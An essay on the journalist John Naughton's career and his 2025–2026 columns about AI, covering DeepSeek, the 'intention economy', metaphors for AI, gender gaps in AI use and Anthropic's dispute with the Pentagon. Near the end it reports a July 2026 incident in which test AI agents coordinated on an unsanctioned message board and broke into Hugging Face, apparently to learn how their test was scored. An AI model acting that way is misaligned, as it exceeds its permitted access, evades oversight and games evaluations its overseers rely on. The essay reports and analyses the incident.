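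Naughton writes in his list of projects that the theses may eventually become a book. He also lists *100 Not Out: A Lockdown Diary* (2020), which he published for the Kindle, and a book about how democracies got into "their current mess", with the working title *How We Got Here*. He gives no publisher or publication date for *How We Got Here*.

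## The Observer: from television critic to columnist on AI

Naughton was already an experienced journalist when he joined the *Observer* in 1987. In the early 1970s he wrote, mainly about science, for the *New Statesman*, a political and cultural weekly. He also wrote for the *London Review of Books*, whose list of his pieces, *John Naughton*, includes "Why the Green Revolution failed", from December 1980. In 1982 he became television critic of *The Listener*, a BBC weekly, a post Grace Wyndham Goldie had held before the war (Moran, *The fall and rise of the TV critic*).

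Naughton succeeded the novelist Julian Barnes as the *Observer*'s television critic and wrote the column until mid-1995. The *Independent* credited Barnes and two other *Observer* critics, Clive James and Martin Amis, with giving television reviewing its intellectual standing. Naughton also wrote about television's effect on politics. His 1988 essay for the *London Review of Books* began with Richard Nixon's alleged advice to Edward Kennedy, who was thinking of running for president, to lose thirty pounds. Naughton's point was that candidates now had to come over well on television to win.

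It is uncertain how many prizes the column won. David Higham Associates' *John Naughton*, a profile by his literary agents, says he was Critic of the Year three times. Weidenfeld & Nicolson's *John Naughton*, a publisher's profile, mentions "several major awards including three nominations as Critic of the Year". Neither gives the years or the awarding body, so the claim is hard to check against lists of winners. Three nominations seems more likely. The publisher's profile calls him a senior lecturer, which dates it to before July 2002 and so closer to the events. A publisher would also be unlikely to write "nominations" about an author who had won.

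He then wrote about the internet for the paper, in a column that became known as Networker. In his 2000 Times Higher Education review, Durham wrote that the column alternated between wonder at the new medium and scorn for people who tried to exploit or dominate it without understanding it. One target was Jack Straw, the home secretary, whose Regulation of Investigatory Powers Bill could have sent people to jail for losing the key to their own encrypted files. Other national papers took up the protest only when the bill reached the House of Lords.

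In 2025 the Guardian group sold the *Observer* to Tortoise Media, a much younger news company. Naughton stayed with the paper, and his columns now appear on its own website instead of the *Guardian*'s.

He also writes a blog, Memex 1.1, named after Vannevar Bush's imagined machine. Subscribers receive it by email at five in the morning on Mondays, Wednesdays and Fridays. A typical issue has a photograph, a quotation, some music to play instead of the radio news, and a "long read". In *Friday 6 March, 2026*, Naughton (2026) followed music by the Grateful Dead with an essay by Sam Freedman on technology companies that now seem more powerful than states. Two days earlier he had recalled underestimating the iPad, which he first took for a device for couch potatoes and has since used almost every day. His comments on other people's articles are often only a word or two, so the blog is better evidence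 of what he agrees with than of his reasons, which he gives in his columns.

### DeepSeek and the intention economy

Early in 2025 Naughton devoted a column to DeepSeek, a Chinese company whose R1 model had alarmed investors. The journalist Garrison Lovely reported that R1 rivalled OpenAI's best model on important tests at about a twenty-seventh of the cost. On 27 January the chip designer Nvidia lost a record $600 billion in market value. Malik (2025), in *deepseek and the not so sputnik moment*, thought the comparison with the first Soviet satellite overblown, because R1 was no faster or cleverer than existing large language models (LLMs) and made things up just as often. But investors had bet that AI companies would need enormous numbers of expensive chips, and a model that was merely as good for much less money was still a reason to doubt that bet.

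In a column of 20 February 2026, Naughton asked what business might replace the attention economy. The most interesting answer he had seen came from two Cambridge researchers, Yaqub Chaudhary and Jonnie Penn, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*. They expect an "intention economy", a market in data about what people intend to do, from buying cinema tickets to voting, and what they "want to want". Companies would gather this data through conversations with chatbots.

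Suppose a woman wants to see a film on Friday. If she scrolls through a social network, a cinema can pay to show her a trailer and hope she is interested. If she asks a chatbot, she may mention that she has had a bad week, that her sister is coming and that they can never agree on a film. The chatbot's owner then knows what she wants, why she wants it and how firmly she has decided, and could sell a cinema chain the chance to influence her before she makes up her mind. A voter who asks a chatbot to compare two candidates' housing policies reveals the same kind of information.

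Search engines have long sold advertisements based on people's stated intentions, such as a search for "cheap flights to Cork". A chatbot can also ask for more information and suggest an answer, and the user may not be able to tell a paid suggestion from an honest one. A company that earns its money from subscriptions has less need to sell information about users' intentions, though it still could. Naughton presented the intention economy as a thesis worth taking seriously, and without evidence of such sales, the argument supports little more than that.

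### Metaphors for AI

In "Ten metaphors for AI", published at Easter 2026, Naughton began with the idea that AI is a "cultural technology", which he took from Alison Gopnik, a psychologist who studies how children learn. On this view, AI is a tool for accessing knowledge, like writing, printing and libraries, and it extends human thought but cannot think. Naughton called this the most realistic way to frame AI.

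The column linked to a post by Brigitte Nerlich, who had been collecting such comparisons for some time and had started to sort them into groups in *Hunting for AI metaphors* (Nerlich, 2024). When she read Naughton's column with visitors, one immediately objected that "cultural technology" was no metaphor. Nerlich agreed in her reply on Making Science Public, *Is 'cultural technology' a metaphor for AI?* She argued that calling language a technology is a metaphor, because nobody invented language and it has no hardware. Fire is somewhere in between, because it is natural but people made it a technology by learning to control it. AI, however, is literally both cultural and a technology. It also has owners, whereas a language belongs to everyone who speaks it. She preferred to call the phrase a framing, and a useful one, because it leads people to ask who shapes AI and whose values it carries.

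The distinction matters for Naughton's claim because a literal description can be false, whereas people judge a metaphor by whether it helps. *AI is Like…*, a literature review, explains why such comparisons matter in policymaking. Naughton's comparison suggests rules for AI like those for publishers and libraries. AI is certainly a technology that people made out of their culture, but it is less certain that it is only a tool for reaching knowledge, since some AI systems now carry out long tasks by themselves. In July 2026 a group of them broke into another company's computers.

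By 26 June, Naughton had changed his comparison. In *What links AI and JMW Turner?*, Naughton (2026) compared AI to the locomotive in Turner's 1844 painting *Rain, Steam, and Speed*. The train is crossing the Maidenhead railway bridge towards the viewer, and mist hides nearly everything else. Turner painted a hare on the track ahead of the train, but it is now invisible because the paint has grown transparent with age. Naughton took the hare to represent humanity. Many people expected the bridge's unusually flat brick arches, designed by Brunel, to collapse, and Naughton saw a parallel in the AI industry, which is laying its track of data centres and Nvidia chips while the train is already running.

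He then said the comparison is imperfect because the hare could at least see the engine. With AI, nobody can make out what is coming, because the systems are black boxes and "opacity is baked into" their design.

That is too strong. Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, have learned to read some of what happens inside a model. In 2024 they found a pattern of internal activity that corresponded to the Golden Gate Bridge, and when they strengthened it, the model kept bringing the bridge into its answers. In 2025 they traced how a model named the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A pattern for Texas became active first and led to "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". But they got a satisfying explanation for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and Naughton is right that nobody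 can inspect a model and predict everything it will do.

The painting also leaves out the people in charge. The Great Western Railway had directors and shareholders, and it needed an Act of Parliament to build the line. Citizens, unlike the hare, can lobby Parliament. Naughton knows this, having spent years arguing that companies should answer for their power, and he attributed the belief that AI is the inevitable future to "our ruling elites". But readers who see themselves as the hare have little reason to do anything except try to escape.

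### Women's doubts about AI

Naughton (2026), in *Monday 19 October, 2026*, reprinted his column "Women increasingly see AI for what it is: mansplaining on a global scale", about people who had declined to embrace AI. It starts from an article in *Wired* by Alessandra Ram, whose husband works for an AI company. When she was at home with their baby, her husband once rang her at 11 at night to make her look at his computer, and she concluded that the household now had two babies. Naughton admitted that her evidence was mostly anecdotal but said it matched his experience. In 2021 he had annoyed some men in the industry by pointing out that its most perceptive critics tended to be women. He also called himself a "gadget freak" whose female friends are never impressed by his latest purchase.

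For firmer evidence he cited an Oxford study, *Women Worry, Men Adopt?* (Stephany and Duszynski, 2026), which used a British government survey of 4,225 adults in 2023 and another 4,947 in 2024. Over the two years, 20.9 per cent of men and 15.5 per cent of women said they used generative AI, such as chatbots, at least once a week for personal purposes. The gap reached 45.7 percentage points among people who thought AI was a risk to mental health and rated their own knowledge of it highly, though this was a small part of the sample.

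Naughton repeated the study's conclusion that women with concerns about AI's effects on society are less likely to use it often. The paper's detailed figures for 2024 are less tidy:

| Per cent using generative AI weekly for personal purposes, 2024 | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 14.7 | 20.4 |
| Sees a risk to mental health | 13.9 | 33.4 |
| Sees a risk to the climate | 18.7 | 27.8 |
| Sees a risk to data privacy | 11.8 | 21.0 |
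| Sees a risk to jobs | 11.9 | 18.7 |
| Believes AI is a big risk to society | 15.2 | 21.2 |

Women who worried about mental health used AI almost as often as women in general. The gap between men and women in that group is wide because men with the same worry used it far more than other men. Women who worried about the climate used it more than average. Only worries about privacy and jobs went with clearly lower use among women, by about three points.

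These raw figures may mislead, because young people use AI most and may also have different worries. Stephany and Duszynski therefore built separate statistical models for men and women in three age groups. Among people aged 18 to 35, concern about AI's risks was the second most useful predictor of weekly use for women and the fifth for men. But these rankings don't show whether concern raises or lowers use, and the models were only moderately accurate, scoring between 0.61 and 0.70 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

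The researchers also matched young adults from 2023 with similar ones from 2024. In pairs where the 2024 person was more optimistic about AI's effect on society, use rose from 14 to 34 per cent among women and from 22 to 38 per cent among men. Only the women's rise was statistically significant, but rises of 20 and 16 points are too close to show that optimism matters more to women. The survey also didn't follow the same people over time, so it can't show whether optimism leads people to try AI or using AI makes them more optimistic.

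Naughton took the findings as a sign of better judgement, "a grown-up, cost-benefit calculation" that the promoters of AI seem unable to make. The survey recorded what people worried about and how often they used AI, but it didn't test whether their worries were accurate or whether they had weighed them against the benefits. A study could show better judgement only by comparing people's estimates of particular risks with what later happened, or by finding that those who held back ended up better off. Stephany and Duszynski do think that women's hesitation may be a reasonable response to real harms. But they also think women who use AI less may miss out on productivity, skills and career benefits. Naughton called the findings "encouraging news" and didn't mention these possible losses. The study also doesn't show that women's scepticism grew, so it doesn't support the "increasingly" in his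 headline.

### A paying customer

Naughton is sceptical of AI but uses it himself. On 2 March 2026 he told readers of his blog that he had used and paid for Claude "almost from the outset". He was writing about a dispute between Anthropic, which makes Claude, and the Pentagon. Under a $200 million contract of July 2025, the US military could use Claude except for mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded the right to use it for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused, he designated the company a supply chain risk, which effectively barred federal contractors from using its technology in government work. Naughton thought this a very good reason to support Anthropic. In *Monday 16 March, 2026*, Naughton (2026) told readers to delete ChatGPT, made by Anthropic's rival OpenAI. He found Claude better as well as "less ethically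 challenged".

The case against him is that an elected government, not a supplier, should decide which lawful weapons its army uses. Naughton himself seemed to worry about companies having that kind of power when he endorsed Freedman's essay the same week. Its main example was Elon Musk, who had restricted Ukraine's use of his Starlink satellites and later blocked Russia's. The two positions are compatible if what matters is whether the state can change suppliers. The Pentagon could look for another one, while armies at war could not easily replace Starlink. Even so, the restraint Naughton admired was a company's own decision, and its managers could reverse it. Customers who switch from ChatGPT to Claude reward better behaviour, but they gain no control over either company.

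Naughton looks to governments as well as customers. On 9 March he recommended a column by Rory Cellan-Jones, with "Yep" as his whole comment. Cellan-Jones contrasted the European Union's AI Act with the American preference for minimal regulation. The act bans some uses, such as scoring citizens on their behaviour, and sets strict rules for others, such as employment and education. Cellan-Jones wanted the British government to ask whether it could trust American technology companies.

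In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board and about 700 had joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the test was scored. In November Naughton recommended an analysis by the AI writer Erik Larson as the best overview he had seen. Larson argued that when an AI system does something supposedly unexpected, the first questions should be technical ones about its prompt, tools, permissions and feedback, and about what its designers had built it to optimise.

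Larson's approach appealed to Naughton, probably because he began in systems engineering and most of Larson's questions concern the relation between the agents and their surroundings. METR's finding about motive also supports this approach, because agents that attack a website to learn how a test is scored are pursuing a goal that the test gave them. But the answers to Larson's questions might not explain why agents that were supposed to work alone began to cooperate. To explain that, investigators may need to know what the models had learned in training, and nobody can see inside the models.

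Larson's approach is also a partial answer to the Turner column. An engineer can make an opaque machine safer by limiting what it can reach, much as signals and brakes protect railway passengers who don't understand the boiler. Naughton hasn't said whether he now finds AI less frightening than he did in June, and his writing in 2026 hasn't grown steadily more or less fearful. In March he agreed with the analyst Benedict Evans that AI was where the web had been in 1996 and 1997, in April he called it a tool like the library, and in June he described it as bearing down on everyone. He makes an exception for the AI company he pays, but his distrust of the others has changed much less.
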